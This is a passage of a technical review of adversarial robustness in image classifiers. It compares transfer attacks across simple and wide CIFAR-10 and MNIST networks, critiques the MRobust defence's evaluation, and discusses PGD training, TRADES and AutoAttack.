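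On CIFAR-10, the wide PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 50.0% of images correctly when PGD used the network's own gradient, and 64.2% when PGD used the gradient of a separately trained copy. For the simple PGD-trained network, the figures are 47.1% and 57.7%. A reader who mistook the diagonal of their transfer table for a white-box test would overestimate robustness by 11 to 14 percentage points.

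Researchers also distinguish between intra-technique transfer, where both models are of the same kind (such as two neural networks), and cross-technique transfer, where they are of different kinds (such as a neural network and a decision tree). A study that uses only neural networks can apply the same distinction to training methods. An attack transferred from one PGD-trained network to another is then intra-technique, and one transferred from an ordinary network to a PGD-trained network is cross-technique. Mądry and colleagues transfer attacks between networks with the same architecture because they expect these pairs to be close to the worst case for the defender.

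An average over all sources can hide the worst case. The wide PGD-trained network's transfer accuracy averages 80.3% over six sources but is only 64.2% against the source most similar to it.

### Simple and wide networks on CIFAR-10

The simple network is a ResNet, and the wide version has ten times as many filters in most layers, which gives those layers about 100 times as many weights. Mądry and colleagues trained networks of each size on unaltered images, FGSM examples or PGD examples. They then made adversarial examples on each network with seven steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255, and tested them on independently trained networks of all six types. The table gives the target's accuracy in percent, with S for a simple source and W for a wide one.

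| Target | Clean images | S, ordinary | S, FGSM | S, PGD | W, ordinary | W, FGSM | W, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7 | 6.6 | 71.6 | 71.8 | 1.4 | 51.4 | 75.6 |
| Simple, FGSM-trained | 87.4 | 66.3 | 40.3 | 58.4 | 65.4 | 26.8 | 66.2 |
| Simple, PGD-trained | 79.4 | 78.1 | 78.2 | 57.7 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 65.2 |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2 | 10.9 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 79.7 |
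| Wide, FGSM-trained | 90.3 | 67.6 | 51.7 | 67.4 | 56.5 | 0.0 | 71.6 |
| Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 72.1 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 64.2 |

The wide ordinary network classified 4.1% of images correctly when the attack used its own gradient, but none of the adversarial images generated from its copy. This is hard to explain, because a transferred attack should not normally be stronger than a white-box attack of the same kind.

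Under attacks from the simple ordinary network, a PGD-trained target is 78.1% accurate if it is simple and 86.4% accurate if it is wide. Clean accuracy also rises, from 79.4% to 87.3%, which accounts for 7.9 of the 8.3 points. The attack lowers each target's accuracy by at most 1.3 points, so it shows very little about the effect of size.

Examples from the simple PGD-trained source are a harder test, and the wide target's accuracy on them is 14.4 points higher (72.1% compared with 57.7%). The difference in clean accuracy explains only about half of this gap. If this were the only PGD-trained source, we would conclude that wide networks resist transferred attacks better.

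The wide PGD-trained source gives a different result. Under its attack, the simple target has 65.2% accuracy and the wide target 64.2%, even though the wide target's clean accuracy is 7.9 points higher. The next table compares the four pairs. Its last column shows the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy, which Kurakin and colleagues use to compare networks of different sizes.

| PGD-trained source | PGD-trained target | Accuracy lost | Share of clean accuracy kept |
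|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | 21.7 points | 73% |
| Simple | Wide | 15.2 points | 83% |
| Wide | Simple | 14.2 points | 82% |
| Wide | Wide | 23.1 points | 74% |

An attack lowers the target's accuracy by 22 or 23 points when the two networks are the same size, and by 14 or 15 points when they differ. The difference in size apparently protected the wide target from the simple source, and the simple target was just as well protected from the wide source. The grid for one-step FGSM attacks has the same pattern, with targets keeping 76% or 77% of their clean accuracy when the sizes match and 84% when they don't.

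Mądry and colleagues conclude instead that greater capacity reduces transfer. They point out that attacks succeed less often between two wide PGD-trained networks, where accuracy is 64.2%, than between two simple ones, where it is 57.7%. But that 6.5-point difference is smaller than the difference in clean accuracy.

They also write that replacing a simple target with a wide one helps against every source, "with few close exceptions". This holds in all nine comparisons with a simple source, but the wide target does worse in five of the nine with a wide source, and two of those five are not close. Widening the FGSM-trained target lowers its accuracy from 65.4% to 56.5% against the wide ordinary source, and from 26.8% to zero against the wide FGSM-trained source.

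The paper gives a single figure for each pair. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is only about half a percentage point, but new training runs could change the results by more than that. The pattern in the four PGD-trained pairs would be more convincing if somebody had repeated the experiment with several training runs of each network.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, found a similar pattern on ImageNet. They studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. They trained a separate network to produce perturbations that make the source model's output for any photograph resemble its output for real images of the chosen class. Within the ResNet and VGG families, these attacks transferred less well as the difference in size between source and target grew, whether the source was larger or smaller.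 For example, attacks made on ResNet-152 worked better on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18, although ResNet-18 is the weaker network.

Attacks transfer better between models trained in similar ways, as Na and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Djilani and colleagues tested the effect of replacing an ordinary source model with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet. The success rate fell by an average of 35 percentage points against an ordinary ResNet-50, but rose by about six against adversarially trained targets. For one attack on a very robust network, it rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. *Defense That Attacks* reported that attacks from adversarially trained models transfer better in general, which conflicts with Djilani and colleagues' result for ordinary targets.

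### Larger targets in other experiments

Djilani and colleagues also compared three adversarially trained targets that differ mainly in size, with between 12 and 69 million parameters and a budget of 4/255. The larger targets resisted AutoAttack and Square Attack better. From the smallest target to the largest, AutoAttack's success rate fell from 50.5% to 42.9% and Square Attack's fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. Transferred attacks showed no such trend. Ten methods, all using ordinary source models, succeeded on between 0.9% and 2.9% of images, and all did best against the middle-sized target.

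The same thing happened with two families of much larger networks. Increasing the size from about 88 million to about 197 million parameters made AutoAttack slightly less successful, while the success rate of the transferred attacks stayed at around 1% or lower.

These attacks had almost no effect on any of the targets, so a larger network had little room to improve. Attacks from ordinary sources on PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks have the same problem. To test whether size helps a robust target, researchers need sources whose attacks can lower its accuracy, which in practice means other robust networks.

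Kurakin and colleagues had earlier reported a clear benefit from increasing network size. They multiplied the number of filters in Inception v3 by factors between 0.5 and 2 and trained each version with and without one-step adversarial examples. An intermediate size was the most robust without adversarial training, but robustness kept rising with size when adversarial examples were included. The largest adversarially trained network was nearly as accurate under one-step attacks as on clean images. But these attacks used each network's own gradient, which training on one-step examples can distort, so the largest network might still have been vulnerable to adversarial images made using another model.

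*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes that extra capacity brings real robustness. It widens a network of four convolutional and three fully connected layers, and finds that the typical size of the input gradient falls as the network grows, on every dataset tested. The paper argues that these smaller gradients make larger networks look more robust to gradient attacks. The advantage disappears when it adds Carlini and Wagner's attack. This argument concerns robustness in general, so it only partly answers a claim about transfer.

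### Larger sources

An attacker can choose the size of the source model but not the target. Wu and colleagues advise against deep source models, partly because of an experiment with fully connected networks trained on MNIST. The table gives the percentage of images that each target misclassified after a one-step FGSM attack with a budget of 40/255, or about 0.16.

| Hidden layers in the source | Target with 0 | Target with 2 | Target with 4 | Target with 8 |
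|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 52.9 | – | 48.3 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 47.3 | 43.1 | – | 44.8 |
| 8 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 29.0 | – |

In this experiment, the source's depth affects the success rate far more than the target's depth does. Increasing the source from no hidden layers to eight cuts the rate by more than half, while changing the target's depth moves it by less than five points.

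The blank diagonal means the paper doesn't show how often FGSM fooled each source network itself. FGSM may have fooled the deepest source less often than the others, in which case that source's examples were weak to begin with and the transfer rate might not fall with depth. The labels are also puzzling. A network with no hidden layers is a linear classifier, which normally reaches about 92% accuracy on MNIST, but the paper reports over 98% for every network.

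The CIFAR-10 results are less consistent. FGSM examples from ResNets with 20, 44 and 56 layers succeeded against a DenseNet (a network in which each layer feeds into all later ones) on 71.6%, 65.8% and 40.3% of images, respectively. Against the 20-layer ResNet, however, examples from the 56-layer ResNet succeeded slightly more often than those from the 44-layer one, at 66.2% compared with 65.4%.

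A small source model must also be accurate for its attacks to transfer well. LeNet, a small and much older design, classified only 76.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its FGSM examples fooled the 20-layer ResNet on 29.0% of images, compared with 72.0% for the DenseNet's examples. Wu and colleagues explain that accurate models must have decision boundaries close to the true ones, and therefore close to each other, whereas an inaccurate model's boundaries lie elsewhere.

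Error rates can also overstate transfer when LeNet is the target. Examples from the 20-layer ResNet had a success rate of 25.4% against it, but LeNet misclassifies 23.1% of unaltered test images. If the success rate covers the whole test set, the attack added only about two percentage points.

The grid from Mądry and colleagues partly contradicts the advice to use small sources. Among ordinary and FGSM-trained networks, the wide source produced stronger attacks than the simple one against all six targets, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point. Among PGD-trained networks, the simple source was stronger against five of the six. Differences between the experiments might explain the conflict with the advice. Wu and colleagues changed the number of layers and used one-step attacks in these comparisons, while Mądry and colleagues changed the width of the layers and used PGD. Making a network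 deeper may not affect transfer in the same way as making it wider.

### Gradient alignment

The usual explanation for transfer is that the gradients of two models point in similar directions. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the source's and the target's loss with respect to the same image. If the target's loss is roughly linear within the budget ε, an FGSM example made on the source changes it by

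$$L_T\big(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_S)\big)-L_T(x)\;\approx\;\varepsilon\; g_T\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_S).$$

Changing a pixel raises the target's loss if the source's and target's gradients have the same sign there, and lowers it if they don't. The effect is larger at pixels to which the target is more sensitive. A transferred attack therefore works well when the signs agree at those pixels and the target's gradient is large, regardless of the size of the source's gradient.

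Suppose the target is the three-pixel classifier from earlier, with the score $2x_1-3x_2+x_3-0.3$, which gives the class A image (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) a score of 0.5. The attacker uses another classifier as the source, with the score $x_1-2x_2-x_3+0.8$, which also puts the image in class A. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 lowers the first pixel and raises the other two, which fools the source. But raising the third pixel increases the target's score, partly offsetting the other two changes, so the score falls only from 0.5 to 0.1 and the target still predicts class A. This drop is two thirds of what FGSM would achieve with the same budget if it were applied to the target directly.

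If the classifiers swap roles, the attack has only half the effect of a direct one. The cosine similarity between the gradients is 0.76 in both cases, but the second classifier is more sensitive to the pixel on which the gradients' signs differ.

Real networks can be far less symmetrical than this. Wu and colleagues found that many-step attacks made on a DenseNet fooled a VGG network on 58.7% of ImageNet photographs, while attacks in the opposite direction succeeded on 15.9%. All the models had classified these photographs correctly before the attack, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the gap. They argue that similar decision boundaries don't fully explain transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions. The formula for the change in loss allows some asymmetry, since it depends on the size of the target's gradient and on which pixels affect the target most.

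Mądry and colleagues trained a large convolutional network on MNIST twice from different starting weights and measured the angle between the two networks' gradients for each test image. These gradients were somewhat aligned, whereas gradients for randomly paired images were not. A network with twice as many filters was slightly more accurate on transferred examples. After FGSM training, the gradients of the two copies were much less aligned and transferred attacks did much less damage, as the explanation predicts. But distorted gradients could also explain the weaker alignment, so this result does not prove that the two networks shared fewer weaknesses.

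These measurements compare networks of the same size. The natural test on CIFAR-10 would be to compare the gradients of a simple and a wide PGD-trained network with those of two simple or two wide ones. The accuracy figures suggest that the gradients of the mixed pair are less similar, but Mądry and colleagues report the angles between gradients only for MNIST.

Rough loss surfaces can also reduce transfer. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network's gradient has a part shared with other networks and a noisy part that is specific to that network and changes over short distances. To reduce the noisy part, they add random noise to many copies of an image and average the gradients. On ImageNet, averaging brought the source model's gradient closer in direction to the target model's, and the similarity grew with the number of copies.

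They also plotted the predictions of two networks around one photograph. A small step along the averaged gradient changed the prediction of both. A small step along what remained of the original gradient changed the source's prediction, but even a large step did not change the target's.

Averaging also makes attacks much stronger. On CIFAR-10, FGSM examples from the 20-layer ResNet succeeded against the DenseNet 71.6% of the time without averaging and 90.0% with it. On ImageNet, averaging changed how a 34-layer source compared with a 152-layer one, as the table shows. Both versions of the attack compute 100 gradients per image.

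| Target | 34 layers, normal attack | 152 layers, normal attack | 34 layers, averaged | 152 layers, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 53.8% | 47.7% | 74.8% | 71.1% |
| VGG-19 | 49.1% | 42.9% | 74.5% | 72.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 51.5% | 52.5% | 76.4% | 81.3% |

With normal gradients, the shallower source leads by about six points against both VGG networks. Averaging the gradients reduces that lead to between two and four points and increases the deeper source's existing lead against the DenseNet. Much of the disadvantage of deep sources therefore seems to come from noisy gradients, which an attacker can smooth out.

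How long the source model is trained can matter more than its depth or width. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved versions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 throughout its training, attacked them with a budget of 0.05, and transferred the attacks to a separately trained ResNet-18. A many-step attack on the fully trained source left the target with 22.4% accuracy, while the same attack on the best partly trained version left it with 2.2%. The best versions came from roughly epochs 20 to 40, while full training took 80 to 89. Miller and Vosoughi attribute the difference to a less sharply curved loss in the partly trained versions, which agrees with the account of noisy gradients.

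A wide network may need more or fewer passes over the training data than a simple one to reach the same stage of training. If researchers train both for the same number of passes, or stop at different points without reporting them, part of any difference between the two as sources of adversarial examples could come from the length of training. This uncertainty also applies to Liu and Lomuscio's comparison of simple and wide networks.

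## Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 compared with gradient-based training

Liu and Lomuscio compare MRobust with PGD training in 32 pairings of source and target, 16 on each dataset. MRobust scores higher in 24 of them and lower in the other eight, in which the attacked images came from an MRobust-trained network. All 32 comparisons use MAttack, the same attack that MRobust uses for training, so the count is weaker evidence of general robustness than it looks.

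### Eight networks per dataset

For each dataset, Liu and Lomuscio trained a simple and a wide network in four ways: on unaltered images, on FGSM examples, on PGD examples, and with MRobust. The simple MNIST network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The wide one has 64 and 128 filters. For CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide. The layer sizes match those of the networks Mądry and colleagues had used on each dataset.

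The budget was ε = 0.1 throughout. Liu and Lomuscio ran MAttack on each of the eight networks and tested the altered images on all eight, giving 64 source-target pairs per dataset. The tables below list sources in rows and targets in columns, the reverse of the original tables, and show only the PGD-trained and MRobust targets. The entries are robustness transferability (RT) in percent, so higher is better for the defender.

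| MNIST source | Simple target, PGD-trained | Simple target, MRobust | Wide target, PGD-trained | Wide target, MRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 80.2 | 83.8 | 81.4 | 85.5 |
| Simple, FGSM-trained | 78.4 | 84.2 | 80.1 | 86.3 |
| Simple, PGD-trained | 81.4 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 86.2 |
| Simple, MRobust | 80.1 | 74.9 | 83.5 | 78.6 |
| Wide, ordinary | 79.2 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 85.1 |
| Wide, FGSM-trained | 76.5 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 85.7 |
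| Wide, PGD-trained | 80.8 | 86.8 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| Wide, MRobust | 82.7 | 79.7 | 82.9 | 80.6 |

| CIFAR-10 source | Simple target, PGD-trained | Simple target, MRobust | Wide target, PGD-trained | Wide target, MRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 69.6 | 73.3 | 70.6 | 75.7 |
| Simple, FGSM-trained | 68.1 | 74.1 | 69.8 | 77.1 |
| Simple, PGD-trained | 70.7 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 76.8 |
| Simple, MRobust | 69.4 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 69.4 |
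| Wide, ordinary | 69.3 | 72.1 | 70.8 | 75.2 |
| Wide, FGSM-trained | 65.9 | 74.9 | 69.2 | 76.6 |
| Wide, PGD-trained | 70.1 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 79.2 |
| Wide, MRobust | 73.2 | 69.3 | 72.8 | 68.3 |

Against sources not trained with MRobust, the MRobust target beats the PGD-trained target of the same size by 3.3 to 8.0 points on MNIST and 2.8 to 9.0 points on CIFAR-10. Against MRobust-trained sources, it trails by 2.3 to 5.2 points on MNIST and 3.5 to 4.9 points on CIFAR-10. MRobust therefore does better on average over all eight sources, but PGD training does slightly better against the worst single source.

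| Target | Mean, PGD-trained | Mean, MRobust | Worst source, PGD-trained | Worst source, MRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple | 79.9 | 82.7 | 76.5 | 74.9 |
| MNIST, wide | 81.7 | 84.6 | 79.5 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10, simple | 69.5 | 72.5 | 65.9 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 71.2 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 68.3 |

The gaps in the worst case are small enough to be due to chance. Liu and Lomuscio do not report how many images they attacked, but if they used all 10,000, the sampling error on the difference between two such scores would be about 0.6 points.

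The mean depends on the mix of sources, and only two of the eight are MRobust networks. For the wide MNIST networks, MRobust leads by an average of 5.0 points on attacks from the other six sources and trails by 3.6 points on attacks from those two. The two training methods would tie if about 58% of attacks came from MRobust-trained sources, or about 61% on CIFAR-10. The better method therefore depends on where a defender expects attacks to come from, and an attacker who knows the defence can choose the source that works best against it.

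Liu and Lomuscio also credit MRobust when a target scores well against images made on an MRobust network. For example, they point out that the wide PGD-trained MNIST network scores 83.5 against images made on the simple MRobust network and 82.7 against images made on the simple PGD-trained one. This shows only that MAttack's images transferred slightly less well from the MRobust network. It does not protect the target's owner, because the attacker can make the images on another network.

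### The effect of network size

The wide MRobust target scores higher than the simple one for every MNIST source, by 0.9 to 3.7 points, and for seven of the eight CIFAR-10 sources. The exception is the wide MRobust source, against which the wide target scores 68.3 and the simple one 69.3.

Width also helps PGD-trained networks for every MNIST source and for seven CIFAR-10 sources, with the same exception. On MNIST the average gain is 1.8 points for both training methods, and on CIFAR-10 it is 2.3 points for MRobust and 1.6 for PGD training. Width might help only because larger networks make fewer mistakes on unaltered images. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the wide PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was 7.9 points more accurate on unaltered images than the simple one, which would be more than enough to explain these gains.

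The example that Liu and Lomuscio give for CIFAR-10 contradicts their own table. They write that the score for a wide MRobust source and a wide MRobust target is higher than the score for a simple MRobust source and the same target. The table has 68.3 for the first pair and 69.4 for the second. The example would not have been a good one even with the right numbers, because it changes the size of the source and leaves the target alone. (The equivalent MNIST example is correct, at 80.6 and 78.6.)

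The four CIFAR-10 pairs in which both networks were trained with MRobust resemble the PGD-trained pairs in the previous section. Attacks did more damage when the two networks were the same size (64.5 and 68.3) than when their sizes differed (69.4 and 69.3), although the difference is small for the wide pair. The MNIST pairs don't follow this pattern.

### Testing with the training attack

An MRobust network is trained on many thousands of MAttack images, while a PGD-trained network is trained on none. Training on an attack can make a network much more resistant to it. In the MNIST experiments of Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, a network trained on PGD examples misclassified about three times as many transferred FGSM images as one trained on FGSM examples. MRobust's training on MAttack images could similarly explain some or all of its lead of three to nine points.

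The test also has the same limitation as MRobust. A network that had become robust only around SIFT keypoints would do well, because MAttack changes nothing elsewhere.

Transferring FGSM and PGD images from the same eight sources would have separated familiarity from robustness, and Liu and Lomuscio already had both attacks because they used them for training. When describing the two attacks, they say they will evaluate MRobust against them, and they conclude that it "can defend against the FGSM and PGD attacks". Elsewhere they add the Carlini and Wagner attack to the list. But they give no scores for any of these attacks, and FGSM and PGD appear in the tables only as training methods.

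### Undefended networks with the highest scores

An undefended network can get a high RT when the attack comes from a defended source. For each source, the table compares the wide undefended network with the best of the six adversarially trained targets.

| Source | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, best defended | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, best defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 15.7 | 85.5 | 10.3 | 75.7 |
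| Wide, ordinary | 5.2 | 85.1 | 8.3 | 75.2 |
| Simple, FGSM-trained | 89.7 | 86.3 | 79.1 | 77.1 |
| Wide, FGSM-trained | 77.2 | 85.7 | 67.6 | 76.6 |
| Simple, PGD-trained | 88.6 | 86.2 | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Wide, PGD-trained | 85.3 | 88.4 | 75.9 | 79.2 |
| Simple, MRobust | 90.1 | 83.5 | 79.6 | 72.9 |
| Wide, MRobust | 90.7 | 84.8 | 79.8 | 74.6 |

On both datasets, the network with no defence scores higher than every defended one against four of the six adversarially trained sources. It is not robust, because adversarial images from another undefended network reduce its score to 15.7 or less. A high RT against the adversarially trained sources may only mean that the attack was weak against that target.

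Part of this is a real effect that other experiments have also found. Attacks transfer best between networks with similar training, so an undefended target is partly shielded from attacks made on a defended source. The way RT counts images may also contribute. MAttack will often fail on a robust source, and Liu and Lomuscio do not say what happens to those images. If it failed on 70% of images and returned them unchanged, and they stayed in the count, a target that classifies 99% of clean images correctly would have an RT of at least 69%, even if every successful attack transferred.

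The diagonals of the full tables, where source and target have the same name, suggest that something like this may have happened. If the source and target were the same network and only successful attacks were counted, every diagonal score would be zero. The scores for the adversarially trained MNIST networks range from 64.2 to 82.4, so either failed searches were counted or the target is a separately trained copy.

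The two undefended sources are the most useful for distinguishing defended networks from undefended ones. Against them, MRobust leads PGD training by 3.6 to 4.1 points on MNIST and 2.8 to 5.1 points on CIFAR-10.

### Clean accuracy and repeated runs

Liu and Lomuscio state that their method causes no loss of accuracy, but the only clean accuracy they report is "up to 95.2%" for the wide CIFAR-10 network. Mądry and colleagues report the same 95.2% for a network with the same filters trained on unaltered images, and its accuracy fell to 87.3% after PGD training. If MRobust did avoid such a loss, that would be an important result. It would also change what the RT scores mean, since a lead of four points could come entirely from fewer mistakes on clean images.

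Each combination of method, size and dataset also has only one trained network. All eight scores in a column come from the same target network, so an unusually good or bad training run would shift the whole column. The 24 wins are therefore closer to four independent observations than to 24. All four agree, so an advantage from the choice of attack is a more likely explanation than luck.

### Faster convergence

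Liu and Lomuscio also claim that MRobust trains faster than PGD or FGSM training. They plot accuracy and loss on adversarial images over the first 2,000 epochs on MNIST and the first 25,000 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training converges fastest on both datasets, followed by MRobust, PGD training and FGSM training. They put MRobust's advantage at 13.2% on MNIST and 5.2% on CIFAR-10.

The paper doesn't define either percentage. Each could refer to the number of epochs, the number of adversarial examples, or the accuracy at some point on the curve. The epoch counts also look too high for full passes over the data, given how long tree searches take. The paper doesn't give a batch size, but if an "epoch" is one training step and each batch held 128 images, a common size, 25,000 steps would be 64 passes and 2,000 steps on MNIST would be about four.

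Even on the most favourable reading, in which MRobust needs 13.2% fewer steps, it saves time only if each step takes less than about 15% longer than a PGD step. On CIFAR-10, the margin is 5.5%. A tree search could easily add more time than that.

A quickly falling loss is not a sign of robustness. Ordinary training converges fastest and produces the least robust networks. The adversarial loss also depends on how hard the adversarial images are to classify, so a method that generates easier images will appear to learn faster.

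In an extreme example from Mądry and colleagues, a wide CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM images classified 95.1% of white-box FGSM images correctly, compared with 90.3% of clean images. Its accuracy against seven-step PGD was zero, a failure that testing on FGSM images alone would have missed. They attribute this to "label leaking", in which the attack produces such a restricted set of images that the network can learn to recognise them.

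### PGD training and TRADES

PGD-trained networks had been tested against a wider range of attacks before MRobust appeared. The table shows the main results of Mądry and colleagues, which use the wide network for CIFAR-10.

| Attack on the PGD-trained network | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest white-box PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
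| PGD from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The white-box figures depend on how much computation the attacker uses. On MNIST, a single run of 40 PGD steps left 93.2% accuracy. Using 100 steps and 20 random starting points lowered it to 89.3%, raising the error rate by more than half with the same perturbation budget.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a variant called TRADES. (Their first author is not the Zhang of the denoiser defence.) It splits the training loss into two parts:

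$$\min_f\;\mathbb E\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises the network when its output on the altered image $x'$ differs from its output on the original, whether or not either is correct. TRADES finds $x'$ with gradient steps, as PGD training does.

A larger 1/λ gives more weight to robustness but lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under white-box PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, accuracy under attack rose from 91.1% to 95.7%, while clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point.

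Zhang and colleagues also tested transferred attacks, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and source | PGD-trained target | TRADES target |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary network | 97.43% | 97.63% |
| MNIST, the other defended network | 97.38% | 97.66% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 84.39% | 87.60% |
| CIFAR-10, the other defended network | 66.00% | 70.14% |

They conclude that TRADES resists black-box attacks better. But on CIFAR-10 the TRADES network was also more accurate than the PGD-trained network on clean images, at 88.64% compared with 85.49%. The attack from the ordinary network lowered the TRADES network's accuracy by 1.0 points and the PGD-trained network's by 1.1, so almost all of the 3.2-point lead under attack was already present on clean images. In the last row, each network is tested on adversarial images made using the other, so the two results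 differ in source network as well as target.

This problem also affects MRobust, but here readers can correct for it because Zhang and colleagues report the clean accuracies. Their white-box results show a clearer benefit. With 1/λ = 6, TRADES kept 56.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Running the attack for 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES figure by only 0.2 points.

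### What different budgets allow us to compare

These accuracies cannot be ranked against the MRobust scores because the perturbation budgets differ. On MNIST, Liu and Lomuscio allowed perturbations a third as large as Mądry and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10, their budget was 25.5/255, more than three times the 8/255 budget. Accuracy can fall steeply over such a range. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the accuracy of a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network under a standard set of attacks fell from 46.95% to 11.48% across four perturbation sizes.

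Results at different budgets can still be compared in one direction, because every change that a small budget permits is also within a larger one. A PGD-trained MNIST network that withstands attacks at ε = 0.3 should do at least as well at 0.1, and Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy was equal or better at budgets below the training budget. Their network got 10.7% of images wrong under the strongest white-box attack at 0.3. Liu and Lomuscio's simple PGD-trained network, with the same layer sizes, got about 20% wrong at 0.1 when the images came from undefended networks, so a transferred attack with a third of the budget apparently caused about twice as many errors as a white-box one.

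The most likely explanation is that Liu and Lomuscio trained their PGD networks for MNIST poorly. They don't report the number of PGD steps, the step size, or the length of training. Counting only the images that fooled the source would also lower RT, but MAttack presumably fools an undefended source on nearly every image, so the effect should be small here. If the PGD-trained networks were weak, MRobust's lead of about four points over them is no evidence that it would beat PGD training done well.

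CIFAR-10 has the opposite discrepancy, with scores that are higher than expected. The wide PGD-trained pair has an RT of 71.9, while the one Mądry and colleagues tested had a transfer accuracy of 64.2%, even though the budget here is more than three times as large and should lower the score. The difference is even larger for the wide FGSM-trained pair, which has an RT of 54.9 compared with their accuracy of zero. MAttack therefore seems much weaker than PGD on defended CIFAR-10 networks. A weak attack can't explain the low MNIST scores, so there may be more than one problem with the experiment.

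### Why MNIST is easy to defend

High accuracy on MNIST, even against a strong attack, would not show much about harder datasets, because rounding each pixel to black or white removes most small changes. At ε = 0.3, an attack can change the rounded value only of pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, or about 47 per image. At ε = 0.1, the range narrows to between 0.4 and 0.6, which contains about 16 pixels if grey levels are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8.

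With rounding alone, the ordinary network of Tramèr and colleagues was at least 88.6% accurate under a white-box attack at ε = 0.3. The wide MRobust network has a mean RT of 84.6 at ε = 0.1 under an attack transferred from other networks. The comparison needs some caution because rounding blocks the gradient that the white-box attack follows, and a search without gradients might reduce accuracy further.

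Mądry and colleagues found that PGD training discovers a similar trick without help. They inspected the first layer of their robust MNIST network and found that only three of its 32 filters did anything, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)=\max(0,\;\alpha x-\beta)$$

for each pixel value x, with constants α and β. It outputs zero for every pixel below β/α. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for instance, a black pixel that an attacker raises to 0.3 still produces zero, and the rest of the network never receives the change.

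They also built these features into a network by hand and trained it normally, but PGD fooled the network on every test image, so thresholding in the form they tried is not sufficient by itself. It does help explain why PGD training can reach about 90% white-box accuracy on MNIST but stays below 50% on CIFAR-10, even though the MNIST attack budget is nearly ten times larger. Colour photographs have many intermediate pixel values, and rounding them would destroy much of the information that a classifier needs.

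### AutoAttack

Researchers now usually test CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists its parts:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It raises the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss.
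- APGD-DLR is the same attack with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack is the random search described earlier, which uses no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under all four attacks. The attacks have no settings to choose, so a researcher cannot make a defence look better by picking a step size that doesn't work against it.

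The second loss deals with a common form of gradient masking. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ are the three highest scores, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} .$$

If a network gives scores of 10, 4 and 1, and the first class is correct, its DLR loss is −6/9, or about −0.67. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes neither the predictions nor the DLR loss, but it reduces the cross-entropy loss from about 0.0026 to about 10⁻²⁶, and the gradient becomes too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to handle reliably. An attack that used only cross-entropy could then fail even though the network was no more robust.

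According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of almost all defences in a large re-evaluation. A copy of the leaderboard from late 2020 lists four published defences with less than 2% accuracy, including one that had appeared at a major conference that year. PGD training held up much better. A network from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they had reported against PGD attacks, and TRADES scored 53.08%, down from 56.6%.

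Liu and Lomuscio could have tested MRobust against PGD or the Carlini and Wagner attack, and either would have given a first indication of how it compares with gradient-based training. They could hardly have used AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020, the same year as their paper.

### CIFAR-10 results since 2020

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with a budget of 8/255. The table combines the averages and the best result from that analysis with older leaderboard entries.

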